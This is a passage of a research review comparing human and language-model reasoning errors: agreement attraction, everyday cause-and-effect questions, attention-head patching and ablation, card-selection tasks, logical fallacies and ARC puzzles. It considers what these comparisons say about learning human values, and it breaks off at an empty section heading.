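Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested models of 14 to 410 million parameters on agreement at many points during training. At first the models preferred the more common verb form, such as "is" over "are". Then they began to follow the number of the word before the verb. At that stage they got better at simple sentences and worse at singular subjects with plural attractors. After that they improved on everything. Attraction in these models looks like a remnant of their early reliance on nearby words.

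That habit of following the latest noun would explain why the match is close for prepositional phrases and poor for relative clauses. "Posters" comes between the subject and the verb, but "musicians" comes before the subject, where the habit has no effect. Retrieval by cues can go wrong in both places. Most of the models did show some attraction in relative clauses, so nearby words can't be the whole explanation, but they seem to affect models more than people. *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer, 2023) found that people and two transformers both made more errors when the attractor was closer to the verb. When it was right beside the verb, the transformers fell almost to chance, while people were still mostly correct.

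Evidence from other languages also points to different algorithms. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) studied nouns whose form is ambiguous. In English, "gardens" could be a subject but "elves'" could not. People make more errors after "The statue in the elf's gardens" than after "The statue in the elves' garden". GPT-2 showed the same difference, with a drop of 2.0 bits for "gardens" and 0.5 for "elves'". This fits retrieval by cues, but "gardens" is also the noun next to the verb.

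Position doesn't favor either noun in the German sentences. Speakers make more errors after "gegen die Demonstrationen" than after "zu den Demonstrationen", because "die", unlike "den", can also introduce a subject. A German GPT-2 didn't reproduce this difference, showing attraction of 0.60 bits in the first case and 0.66 in the second. In Russian, some singular nouns look exactly like plurals, and these mislead people but not the models. Turk and Neu suggest that people are more easily misled by a word's form, while models rely more on the surrounding sentence to interpret it.

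### Copied errors

The copying account requires people's attraction errors to be in the training text, and they do occur in print. Wagers and colleagues found them in well-edited prose, including in relative clauses such as "errors that classification software make". A language model is also right to give such errors some probability, because its task is to predict what people write. If people write "were" more often after "the key to the cabinets" than after "the key to the cabinet", a good predictor will give "were" a higher probability after the first phrase.

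Copying could also explain why models from the same family resemble one another, since they learned from similar text. Copying alone doesn't explain the trouble with relative clauses, unless errors there are rarer in print.

Some evidence shows that attraction can arise without copying. Linzen and Leonard removed the examples in which the verb to be predicted disagreed with its subject before training their networks, and the networks still made attraction errors. Michaelov and Arnett found that attraction appeared within the first few hundred steps of training, before the models had mastered the agreement rule. This also suggests that the error wasn't copied, because a model that learned it from rare exceptions in print would more likely pick it up late. But neither study used the models that von der Malsburg and Padó tested, and Linzen and Leonard's networks learned a narrower task.

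Von der Malsburg and Padó recommend analyzing the training data. The obvious first step is to count how often each kind of agreement error occurs there and compare the counts with the size of the attraction effect. The counts alone would not show whether a model has humanlike memory or copies errors from its training data, because sentences that confuse readers also confuse writers. Either kind of model would show the most attraction where printed errors are most common.

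A more decisive test would be to train two models on the same text, with the agreement errors left in for one and corrected for the other. If the second model made no attraction errors, copying would explain the first model's. If the second model still made them, it would be producing them without copying, though not necessarily in the way people do. Adding errors that people never make to the training text would show how readily a model picks up an error from text alone.

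### Larger models

The models in the 2026 study are tiny by current standards, and several studies suggest that larger ones make fewer agreement errors. *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers* (Wilson, Zhou and Frank, 2023) found that larger versions of Google's T5 did better, especially with singular subjects, where people make most of their attraction errors. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) tested how well three OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 judged whether sentences were grammatical. The models labeled sentences grammatical far too often, and attraction sentences were the only kind, out of eight, for which they identified ungrammatical examples more often than chance.

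The clearest case of models outperforming people involves nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews the dispute over these sentences. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that GPT-2 and similar models scored below chance on them, while people did better. Lampinen objected in 2024 that the people had received instructions and the models had not. When he first gave two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla two example sentences, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost every structure. Both improved further with eight examples.

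The earlier gap thus came partly from how it was measured. The same objection is weaker against von der Malsburg and Padó, because the human readers didn't know that any sentences would contain grammatical errors, and the models, which were given no examples, were in much the same position.

Lappin cites a simple explanation from Oh and Linzen for why models surpass people at agreement. A transformer has perfect access to every earlier word in its context, while a person has to retrieve the subject from limited memory. If that limit causes attraction in people, there is no reason to expect a system without it to keep making the error, and the strongest current models probably make it very rarely.

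A weaker form of attraction may persist in larger models. For the prepositional phrases in the 2026 study, each tenfold increase in model size added about 1.5 bits to the surprisal of wrong verbs, but the attraction effect did not detectably shrink. A larger model could therefore choose the right verb every time and still assign the wrong one lower surprisal after "cabinets" than after "cabinet". None of these studies ran the eight conditions on a model with more than 4 billion parameters, so nobody knows how far this pattern continues.

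### From grammar to moral concepts

People who say "the key to the cabinets are" know the rule they have broken. In the terms Firestone borrowed from psychology, the error is a failure of performance, not competence. A model that makes the same error may therefore resemble people in how it looks up the subject rather than in how it groups cases. A large model that never makes the error could have the same category of subject as people but a better memory. The error's disappearance in larger models is therefore poor evidence that their concepts have become less like ours.

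Grammatical number is also an unusually simple category. It has two values in English, word endings usually mark it, and the subject determines the correct verb form. By contrast, whether an act is a betrayal depends on what one person led another to expect. Lappin, following Mahowald and colleagues, distinguishes formal competence, the command of a language's structure, from functional competence, the use of language to reason about the world. A match in agreement errors concerns only formal competence. People use separate brain mechanisms for the two, and models have been much better at formal competence.

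One kind of attraction involves meaning. People judge "The drawer with the knife cut the bread" more plausible than "The drawer with the handle cut the bread", although the drawer does the cutting in both. On the retrieval account, readers who reach "cut" search memory for a subject that can cut things, and "knife" partly matches. Timkey and Linzen's network with a single attention head reproduced both this effect and number attraction. It must therefore link knives with cutting, which is closer to a concept of the world than any verb ending. But "knife" and "cut" often appear together in text, so an association between the words could produce the same result. A harder test comes from reasoning errors in which an argument's content sways people's judgment of its logic.

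The relative-clause result is more worrying for value learning, which depends on extending judgments to new cases. These models matched people closely on prepositional phrases but much less closely on relative clauses, although the same agreement rule applies to both. If a shared error doesn't carry over from one construction to the other, it gives little reason to expect a model to extend judgments about promises or harm as we do.

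## Errors about everyday cause and effect, traced inside the model

Errors about everyday cause and effect bear more closely on value learning than errors about verbs do, because predicting whether an act will hurt someone takes the same kind of knowledge as predicting what happens to a glass when someone bumps the table. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan compared these errors in people and language models, then looked inside the models for the parts that produce them.

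The researchers wrote 433 short questions, most of them about a character called Ali. One reads, "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove," and asks whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The answer key counts "colder" as right, because the soup isn't on the stove. Only 31 percent of people chose it. When the soup was on the stove, 85 percent correctly chose "warmer".

### A close match by category, a looser one by question

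Studdiford and Lupyan collected answers from 142 people, who each saw 55 of the questions. The participants were right 71 percent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 percent. The study also covered 46 models. For the 42 whose weights are public, they measured how strongly each model favored the right answer over the wrong one. The model that matched people best was gemma-4-12b, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, which was right only 61 percent of the time.

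The questions fall into 11 categories, such as changes of state, left and right, and compass directions. Each category has two versions, one about the outcome of an action and the other about its cause, which makes 22 groups of questions. Across these groups, human accuracy and gemma-4-12b's preference for the right answer had a correlation of 0.89. People and the model both did well when an action had its usual effect, as when pouring water into a cup makes the cup wet. They did worse when the action changed nothing, and had particular trouble with compass directions.

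That correlation is the highest among the 42 models, and each group averages about 20 questions. The match is looser within a category. The regression results imply that when gemma-4-12b favored the right answer by one standard deviation more, people were about 10 percentage points more likely to give it. The average across all 42 models was under 3 points, and it was close to zero in two of the three compass categories.

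Familiar wording doesn't explain the match. Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common each question's three-word sequences are and for the question's surprisal under GPT-2. The average across models fell only from 2.7 points to 2.6.

Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors either. In the retest of another 70 people, those who missed a question the first time had 3.84 times the odds of missing it again, and participants defended their wrong answers in writing.

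Shared difficulty probably accounts for part of the match between human and model errors. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, wrote more on the questions that people missed more often, even within a category, possibly because those questions take more steps. But difficulty alone would push people's accuracy towards 50 percent, and on many questions they scored well below that, so something was drawing them to the wrong answer.

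### Was "warmer" a mistake?

Someone who reads that Ali turned on the stove may assume that the stove has something to do with the soup, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention it. Perhaps Ali is about to heat the soup. Hilton argues in *The Social Context of Reasoning* that the social rules of communication require listeners to go beyond the information in a message, whereas psychologists have tended to assume that a rational person uses only what the task states.

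In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer make a similar argument about the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They found that people interpret "probability" in nonmathematical senses, so a sensible inference about what the experimenter means can look like faulty reasoning.

The instructions for the soup question make this more plausible, because people and models had to give the most likely word to fill a blank, not predict what would happen in a real kitchen. In a story that mentions soup and a stove, "warmer" may well be the more likely word.

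Some of the answer key is also doubtful. In a follow-up, Studdiford and Lupyan replaced the soup with 15 other foods and drinks and counted "colder" as correct for all of them, including steak, chicken and fish. But a steak straight from the fridge gets warmer on a table. In another question, Ali throws a bowling ball, and the keyed answer is that it stays close to him. About 90 percent of people said it ended up far away, but that answer is not a failure of causal reasoning.

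In the follow-up, 79 percent of people chose "colder" when coffee was on the table, but fewer than 1 percent did when it was stew, the study's most extreme human result. The choice of food is relevant to why Ali would turn the stove on, although Studdiford and Lupyan treat it as irrelevant because neither the coffee nor the stew is on the stove. People heat stew on a stove more often than coffee, and coffee is known for going cold on tables. This result can't separate inference from association, because readers should answer the two questions differently whether they are working out what Ali intends or merely associating stew with stoves.

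Asking for the cause comes closer to separating them. The table includes Gemma-3-27b, a larger model from an earlier generation, for which the study lists answers to individual questions. About 18 people answered each question, so the percentages are rough.

| Ali turns on the stove, and... | Right answer | People correct | Gemma-3-27b |
|---|---|---|---|
| the soup is on the stove. Does it get warmer or colder? | Warmer | 85% | Right |
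| the soup is on the table. Does it get warmer or colder? | Colder | 31% | Wrong |
| the soup gets warmer. Where was it? | Stove | 100% | Right |
| the soup gets colder. Where was it? | Table | 95% | Wrong |

Once the question states that the soup got colder, readers no longer have to guess what Ali intended, and nearly all of them answer that it was on the table. Gemma-3-27b still answered that it was on the stove. A crude association of soup with stoves and warmth would produce all four of the model's answers, but not the human ones. People and the model therefore seem to have given the same answer to the 31 percent question for different reasons. A shared error can hide this kind of difference, though this example covers only one model and one group of questions.

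Some human errors are harder to excuse. In another set of questions, Ali knocks over an empty container, and people were twice as likely to think the table got wet if the container was a teapot rather than a jar. A cooperative reader would assume the word "empty" was included because it matters, and so has good reason to answer "dry".

The compass questions are similar. When people were told that Milwaukee is east of Ali after Ali turns around, only 18 percent said that it had been east of Ali beforehand. The mention of turning may have made the others think that it mattered, but under any sensible interpretation, turning around doesn't change the city's direction from Ali.

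*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) recounts an experiment that suggests a way to find out how many of the errors come from assumptions about relevance. People who hear "pick up the tall cup" normally look at the tall cup sooner if there is also a short one, because "tall" suggests a contrast. They showed no sign of this inference when they believed the speaker had a language impairment and had heard the speaker mislabel objects and add needless descriptions. Researchers could similarly tell participants that a computer had combined the sentences about Ali at random. If people then stopped answering "warmer", the answer came from an assumption about why the writer mentioned the stove. If they still answered "warmer", association would be the better explanation.

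The retest can't settle this, because people who interpret a question the same way both times will give the same answer. Their written justifications might help if they mention heating the soup.

If "warmer" is a reasonable inference, a model that makes the same inference shares a human way of understanding language rather than a human mistake. That could be more useful for value learning than a shared mistake, because people leave much of what they want unsaid.

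### Finding the heads that respond to content

A model's answers don't show whether it applied an abstract rule or reacted to particular words. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore examined the models' attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words in a text. They used activation patching, which replaces some of the numbers that a model's components output during one run, called activations, with those from another run.

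*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum sentence, but replaces one activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions; if the answer doesn't change, the information is elsewhere.

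The method's results depend on how the two texts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where a model tracks the language, while activations from a sentence about the Louvre would show where it tracks the landmark.

Studdiford and Lupyan used this to sort the heads. They started from a question such as one in which a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around. Three variants changed the relation, for example from north to south, which changes the right answer. Three others changed only the object, for example from a painting to a vase, which doesn't. For each head, they estimated how much its activation from a variant would shift the model's preference on the original question:

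$$\Delta = \mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}$$

Here LD is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. If LD is 4 in the original run and 1 after the swap, Δ is 3. Averaging Δ over the questions gives each head one score for changes of relation and another for changes of object. Studdiford and Lupyan called a head content-sensitive if its object score was much higher than its relation score, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse was true.

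The models contain both content-sensitive attention heads, which tend to sit in earlier layers, and abstraction-sensitive ones, which tend to sit in later layers. The models evidently represent relations such as "north of" somewhat independently of the objects involved.

### Removing heads to see what the match depends on

Studdiford and Lupyan then used ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what its behavior depends on. They set the outputs of the most content-sensitive heads to zero, starting with a few and eventually reaching half of all heads, and recalculated the model's correlation with people each time. They did the same with abstraction-sensitive heads and with randomly chosen heads.

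Removing just a few content-sensitive heads from gemma-4-12b weakened its correlation with people. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than removing random heads did. On average, the correlation was 0.20 lower without the content-sensitive heads than without the same number of abstraction-sensitive heads. Across 15 models, this gap averaged 0.14.

In a further test, Studdiford and Lupyan left the model intact and used the activations of a few heads to predict how many people would get a question right. They tested the predictions on questions they had not used for fitting. Content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than abstraction-sensitive heads did, but with controls for category, question version and familiar wording, this advantage was at most about 5 percent of the variation between questions.

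So the shared errors in these models seem to come from sensitivity to surface content, even though the models also represent the relations that should determine the answers.

The ablation results are weaker evidence for this than they look. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain that setting a component to zero deletes the information it carried and may also disrupt later components by giving them a value they never received in training. In one task with a small GPT-2, they replaced each component's output with whatever constant did the least damage. For the typical component, this caused only 11 percent of the damage that zeroing did, so most of its apparent importance came from the disruption rather than from lost information.

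The content-sensitive heads are mostly in early layers, where removing a head can disrupt more of the model because more layers come after it. The random heads came from anywhere in the model, so they don't control for this. Random heads from the same layers would have been a better comparison. Removing content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more than removing other heads did, which is as consistent with general damage as with a special role in humanlike errors.

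Removing the abstraction-sensitive heads may have understated how much they matter in normal use. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher switches off the head that normally does a job. In one study, the backups made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

The sorting is approximate. To save computation, Studdiford and Lupyan counted only each head's direct contribution to the final answer, not its contribution through later heads. They checked this shortcut against actual ablations of single heads and found close agreement. But their formula keeps the sign of each effect, so if a head favors the right answer for a vase and the wrong one for a statue, its effects could average to zero and make it look insensitive to content.

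They then repeated the analysis on the follow-up questions, and content-sensitive heads again mattered most. That result was partly guaranteed, because only the object changes within each set of questions, from coffee to stew or from teapot to jar. So only something that responds to the object could make one question harder than another.

Better support comes from a study that didn't disable any part of the model. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) studied syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though it is false. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model recognized every valid argument with a true conclusion as valid, but only 61 percent of valid arguments with a false conclusion.

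Bertolazzi and colleagues found one pattern of activity that made models answer "valid" and another that made them answer "true". The patterns were similar, and adding the one for "true" could make a model call an invalid argument valid. The more alike the patterns were in a model, the more an argument's content affected whether the model called it valid. Separating the patterns reduced this bias and improved accuracy. These models have something like a concept of validity, but it is mixed up with a concept of truth.

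### Whether human concepts depend on content too

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people also reason by matching patterns. They cite Lupyan's earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers often still mistake 798 for an odd number. Many of those who classify it correctly call it "less even" than 400. Everyday problems are open-ended and their details usually matter, so a reasoner who ignored those details would often do worse.

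Pattern matching can also achieve more than people often assume. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave language models sentences with most or all of the content words replaced by nonsense. From "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", a model recovered "He dragged a spare chair". If human concepts consist of patterns like these, a model that depends on content the way people do shares those concepts, including their errors.

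The nonsense sentences complicate this argument because they contain almost no familiar content, so the model must have relied on their structure. Pattern matching therefore can't simply mean sensitivity to content. Even if content-sensitive heads are behind an error, the abstraction-sensitive heads may also be matching patterns.

A less favorable reading is that the shared errors don't involve the concepts that matter for value learning. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that people who say the painting is now south of Ali can see their error on reflection. In Firestone's terms, they have the competence but their performance falls short. Value learning needs the concepts people would rely on after such reflection. If shared errors come from the parts of a model that respond to paintings and teapots, they are weak evidence about whether its abstract representation of "north of" resembles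 the human one, and even weaker evidence about its representation of harm.

Researchers can't decide between these readings by experimenting inside models, because they can't do the same patching and ablation on the human participants. A model might reproduce people's answers by tracking content while people reach them by working out what Ali intends, and the soup questions suggest that this sometimes happens. These shared errors are therefore weak evidence that a model could learn human values, though they do support the claim that it can predict people's quick answers to similar questions.

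### Models that outperform people

DeepSeek-R1 answered 90 percent of the questions correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 87 percent, and people 71 percent. Studdiford and Lupyan adapted the question format from *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* by Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), but in that earlier study people outperformed all 20 models.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 also matched people less closely, because they avoided many of the mistakes that people made. Some of this difference is a mathematical consequence of making fewer errors, as it is for the most accurate vision models. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that further training taught these models to form abstractions better suited to the task. They doubt that the models' representations are more abstract than those of the other models.

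Bertolazzi and colleagues show that errors can disappear without any change to what a model has learned. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, its accuracy was 35 percentage points lower on arguments whose content suggested the wrong answer than on those whose content suggested the right one. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the gap was 10 points. The model was the same in both cases, so a loss of human concepts can't explain the smaller gap.

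People might also change their answers if they had longer to think. Studdiford and Lupyan's retest repeated questions without telling participants why their first answers were wrong, so it measured how stable the answers were rather than what people would say on reflection. DeepSeek-R1's answers might match people's more closely after those people had talked the compass questions through, and that match would matter more for value learning than a match with their first answers.

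## Logical fallacies in weaker and stronger models

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people on the everyday scenarios but matched them less closely. If that happens generally, shared errors can only be evidence about weaker models, while alignment researchers worry most about stronger ones. Logic problems are a good place to check because a computer can verify whether a conclusion follows, and psychologists have studied for decades where people go wrong.

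### Wason's card task

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested people's logic with a puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. Which cards do you have to turn over to test the rule? The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. People usually choose D and 3, and fewer than 10 percent solve abstract problems of this kind.

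People do much better with a familiar rule. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", many more people correctly choose "beer" and "16". Psychologists call this difference a content effect because the rule's content has changed but its logic hasn't.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested people and models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on problems they had newly written, so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers. People and models both did better on the card task when the rule was realistic, and both tended to accept invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions.

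People and models made different errors on the card task, though. People often chose the two cards that match the rule, or both letters, or both numbers. The larger models were generally more accurate than people, and when they went wrong they more often chose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. Part of this difference may come from the scoring method, since some models' errors looked more human when Lampinen and colleagues didn't correct for how probable each answer was to begin with.

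Content effects in models have two possible origins. Models may copy people's bad inferences from the training text. Alternatively, they may develop the same bias without copying it. Most text is believable, so expecting believable conclusions may help a model predict the next word, much as it helps people reason correctly in familiar situations.

The content effect persists in newer models. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 160 card problems. Half the problems used rules about what someone must do, such as a nurse having to wear gloves around spilled blood, and half used rules pairing arbitrary properties. Three of the four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, solved at least 97 percent of the problems about what someone must do but only 53 to 70 percent of the arbitrary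 ones.

Abe and colleagues also checked which wrong cards the models chose. People tend to pick the cards that match the words in the rule, even if the rule contains a "not". If the rule is that a card with an odd number does *not* have an uppercase letter on the back, they still pick the odd number and the uppercase letter, which is the correct answer for this rule. A model with this matching bias should choose unnecessary cards mainly when they match the rule's words.

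On the arbitrary rules, Google's Gemma 3 27B showed the human tendency to choose cards that match the words in the rule. It chose an unnecessary card for the "then" part in 70 percent of cases when the card matched the words and in 2.5 percent when it didn't. For Qwen3-32B, a more accurate reasoning model, the figures were 17.5 and 32.5 percent, the reverse of the human pattern. The other three reasoning models leaned the same way as Qwen3-32B, two of them only slightly, and each figure is based on only 40 problems. Still, the better models' remaining errors looked less human on this task.

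### Fallacies that a theory predicts

In *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with more problems and more models. They used the erotetic theory of reasoning, which holds that people treat the first thing they hear as a question with several possible answers, and the next fact as pointing to one of them.

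For example, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In unpublished data, 60 percent of people said yes. The theory explains their mistake in three steps:

1. They hold two possibilities in mind, one with an ace and a king, the other with a queen and a jack.
2. They hear that Sally has a king. The first possibility includes a king and the second doesn't, so they drop the second.
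3. In the possibility that remains, Mary has an ace.

The mistake is in the second step. Sally can have a king even if John has the queen and someone else has the jack.

A person who asks whether John could still have the queen will bring back the second possibility and avoid the fallacy. In *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), Koralus and Wang-Maścianica explain that correct and fallacious reasoning come from the same basic process, and that correct conclusions are those that survive further questions. They also found that the theory predicted the answers of OpenAI's larger models better than those of its smaller ones.

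To test many more models, Richardson and colleagues generated problems with PyETR, a program that calculates what the theory predicts. They started from textbook problems and changed them at random, for example by adding a property or negating a statement. They kept a problem only if the theory predicted a single conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. This gave them 383 problems, which they set in 12 mostly fantastical scenes, such as an alchemist's laboratory where cosmic dust may be "time-bending". The answers to such problems are unlikely to be in the models' training text. The researchers asked the models what followed from the premises and told them that the answer might be nothing.

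The 38 models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured capability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Among models with higher scores, a larger share of wrong answers tended to be fallacies predicted by the theory. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, so scores account for about an eighth of the variation in that share between models. Chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 2.6% of the time.

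Reversing the order of the premises often prevents people from committing a fallacy. It also significantly reduced fallacies in 27 of the 38 models. The logic is the same in either order, so logical difficulty can't explain the effect. However, in the example that Richardson and colleagues print, the reversed problem also has a new setting.

The study's main weakness is that no people answered the 383 problems. An error counts as "human-like" if the theory predicts it, and the theory could be wrong about some of these problems. The share of human-like errors could also be rising because stronger models give fewer garbled answers, which match no prediction, even if their reasoning is no more human.

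A model can also give a human-like wrong answer without a human-like explanation. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave one of the predicted wrong answers, then justified it by claiming that two compatible premises contradicted each other and discarding one. An explanation written after an answer may not reflect how the model reached it, but this one doesn't support the idea that the model reasoned as the theory describes.

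### The share of errors and the number of errors

A larger share of human errors doesn't mean more human errors. Suppose three models each answer 100 problems:

| Model | Wrong answers | Human fallacies | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Strong | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Strongest | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The strongest model has the highest share and commits the fewest fallacies. The share is more useful for predicting its mistakes, and the number of fallacies is more useful for estimating how often it will reason like a person.

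Accuracy ranged from 19 to 92 percent and had no correlation with capability. The number of predicted fallacies didn't detectably rise or fall with capability either. But if the total number of errors stays the same and the share that are humanlike grows, the number of humanlike errors should grow too. There may therefore be an increase that was too small to detect among models with such different accuracies.

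The scoring may help explain why stronger models were no more accurate. Any conclusion that followed from the premises counted as correct, including a repeated premise or the statement that nothing follows, so a weak model could score well by giving safe answers like these.

The 2025 paper says in one place that stronger models become significantly more likely to commit humanlike errors, which is more than these results show. The abstract of the conference version, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2026), refers only to the share of errors that are humanlike.

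### Causal judgments without the human biases

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models 11 kinds of question that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. All the questions involve two independent causes of one effect. An example of this structure is a cellar that either rain or a leaking pipe can flood.

People show two biases in such cases. If the cellar is flooded and you learn that it rained, a leaking pipe becomes less likely, because the rain already explains the water. This is called explaining away, and people do too little of it. In the students' answers, the second cause became only about 10 percentage points less likely. The other bias appears when people don't know whether the cellar is flooded. Learning that it rained should then not change their estimate for the pipe, but it does.

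Most models had neither bias. They did much more explaining away than the students did, and most treated the two causes as independent. A minority linked the causes as people do. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt led more models to link them, but still less than people did.

The models' overall agreement with people was still high, with correlations of up to about 0.85. For instance, both models and people judged the effect more likely when more causes were present. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would have concluded that the best-matching models reason much as people do, and would not have noticed that the human biases were missing.

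To find out what people and models were assuming, Dettki and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their answers:

$$P(\text{effect}) = 1-(1-b)(1-m_1)^{C_1}(1-m_2)^{C_2}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are each 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the strengths of the causes, and $b$ is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. With $b = 0.2$ and both strengths at 0.7, the cellar floods with probability 0.2 if neither cause is present, 0.76 if one is, and 0.93 if both are. For most models, the fitted strengths were higher relative to $b$ than they were for people, so these models treated the stated causes as almost the only ones and allowed less than people did for unmentioned causes.

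The human answers may therefore not be mistakes. The questions gave no base rates, so they have no single correct answer, and nobody told the participants to ignore unmentioned causes, such as a storm that could both bring rain and damage a pipe. As with the soup and the stove, people may have been answering a more realistic question than the one the experimenters intended.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue more broadly, in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, that whether a bias helps depends on the situation. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two are equally good. This preference is a logical error, but a doctor who knows the alternatives may choose the survival wording to give a patient hope, and the patient's response to it can be useful. Anyone who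 removes the bias from a model has to decide which outcomes are better, so a model without it isn't neutral.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it is more convincing for some biases than for others. I can't easily think of a situation in which Sally having a king would prove that Mary has an ace, although ignoring some possibilities may save effort elsewhere. The argument is stronger for the causal questions, where a model that matches the textbook more closely than people do may have lost, or never had, the human habit of allowing for what nobody mentioned.

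### Telling human errors from model errors

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, November 2026) compared human and model errors on the same puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Solvers draw their own answer instead of choosing from a list, so they can go wrong in many ways.

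For each puzzle, the researchers had a short program that carries out the correct rule. For each wrong answer, they asked a language model to suggest small changes to that program, and kept the versions that reproduced the wrong answer exactly or almost exactly. They found such a version for about half of the human errors and 51 to 63 percent of the models' errors, and used the changes to describe what went wrong.

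Next they trained classifiers to tell from these changes whether a person or a model had made an error. They used the 56 puzzles on which people and all the tested models made errors, and tested the classifiers on puzzles left out of training. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a classifier correctly ranks a human error and a model error on the same puzzle. For all models together the AUC was 0.65 to 0.69, depending on the type of classifier, compared with 0.5 for guessing. People solved about 60 percent of the puzzles on a single attempt.

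| Model | Puzzles solved | AUC against people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium or low effort | 51% or 25% | 0.68–0.77 |

The classifiers were worse at telling the more accurate models' errors from human errors, and were not reliably better than guessing. This fits the result of Richardson and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifiers had much less to learn from at high effort, where GPT-OSS-120B made 652 usable errors, compared with 2,491 at low effort. They were also given only which operations had changed in the program, and might have done better with more detail.

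People and models made the same broad kinds of errors, most commonly relying on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the least common shape should turn red, but many people colored the rightmost shape red, following a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. Such errors made up 45 percent of the human errors that the programs could reproduce, and 43 to 64 percent of the models' errors.

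Errors in the same broad category can have different causes. Both people and models often settled on a rule that fitted only some of the examples. People's rules fitted the first examples more often than the last (41 percent versus 17 percent), as if they had stopped checking early. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort had the same tendency. LeGris and colleagues point out that puzzle designers may put the simpler examples first, but that should have affected the other models too. The errors also differed in detail. Extra arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in about 5 percent of human errors and 10 to 16 percent of the models' errors, while people more often skipped a single drawing or coloring step.

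People and models also failed on different puzzles. Across all 400 puzzles, the correlation between human and model success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. The classifiers couldn't detect this difference because they compared errors only on puzzles that people and all the models sometimes failed.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from which answers the researchers counted. Both Richardson and colleagues and LeGris and colleagues assessed how human the wrong answers were. Dettki and colleagues looked at all the answers, as Studdiford and Lupyan did for the everyday scenarios. A model that rarely errs, but errs in human ways when it does, will look more human by the first method than by the second.

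Abe and colleagues also looked at wrong answers and found that the better models' errors were less human. The stronger models in the erotetic study weren't more accurate than the weaker ones, so they are not examples of models that rarely err. The trend probably depends on which human error one looks for. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026.

A model's errors can also change with how long it reasons. At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly three times as many puzzles as at low effort, and its errors became harder to tell from human ones, even though the network and its learned concepts were the same.

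### When the errors disappear

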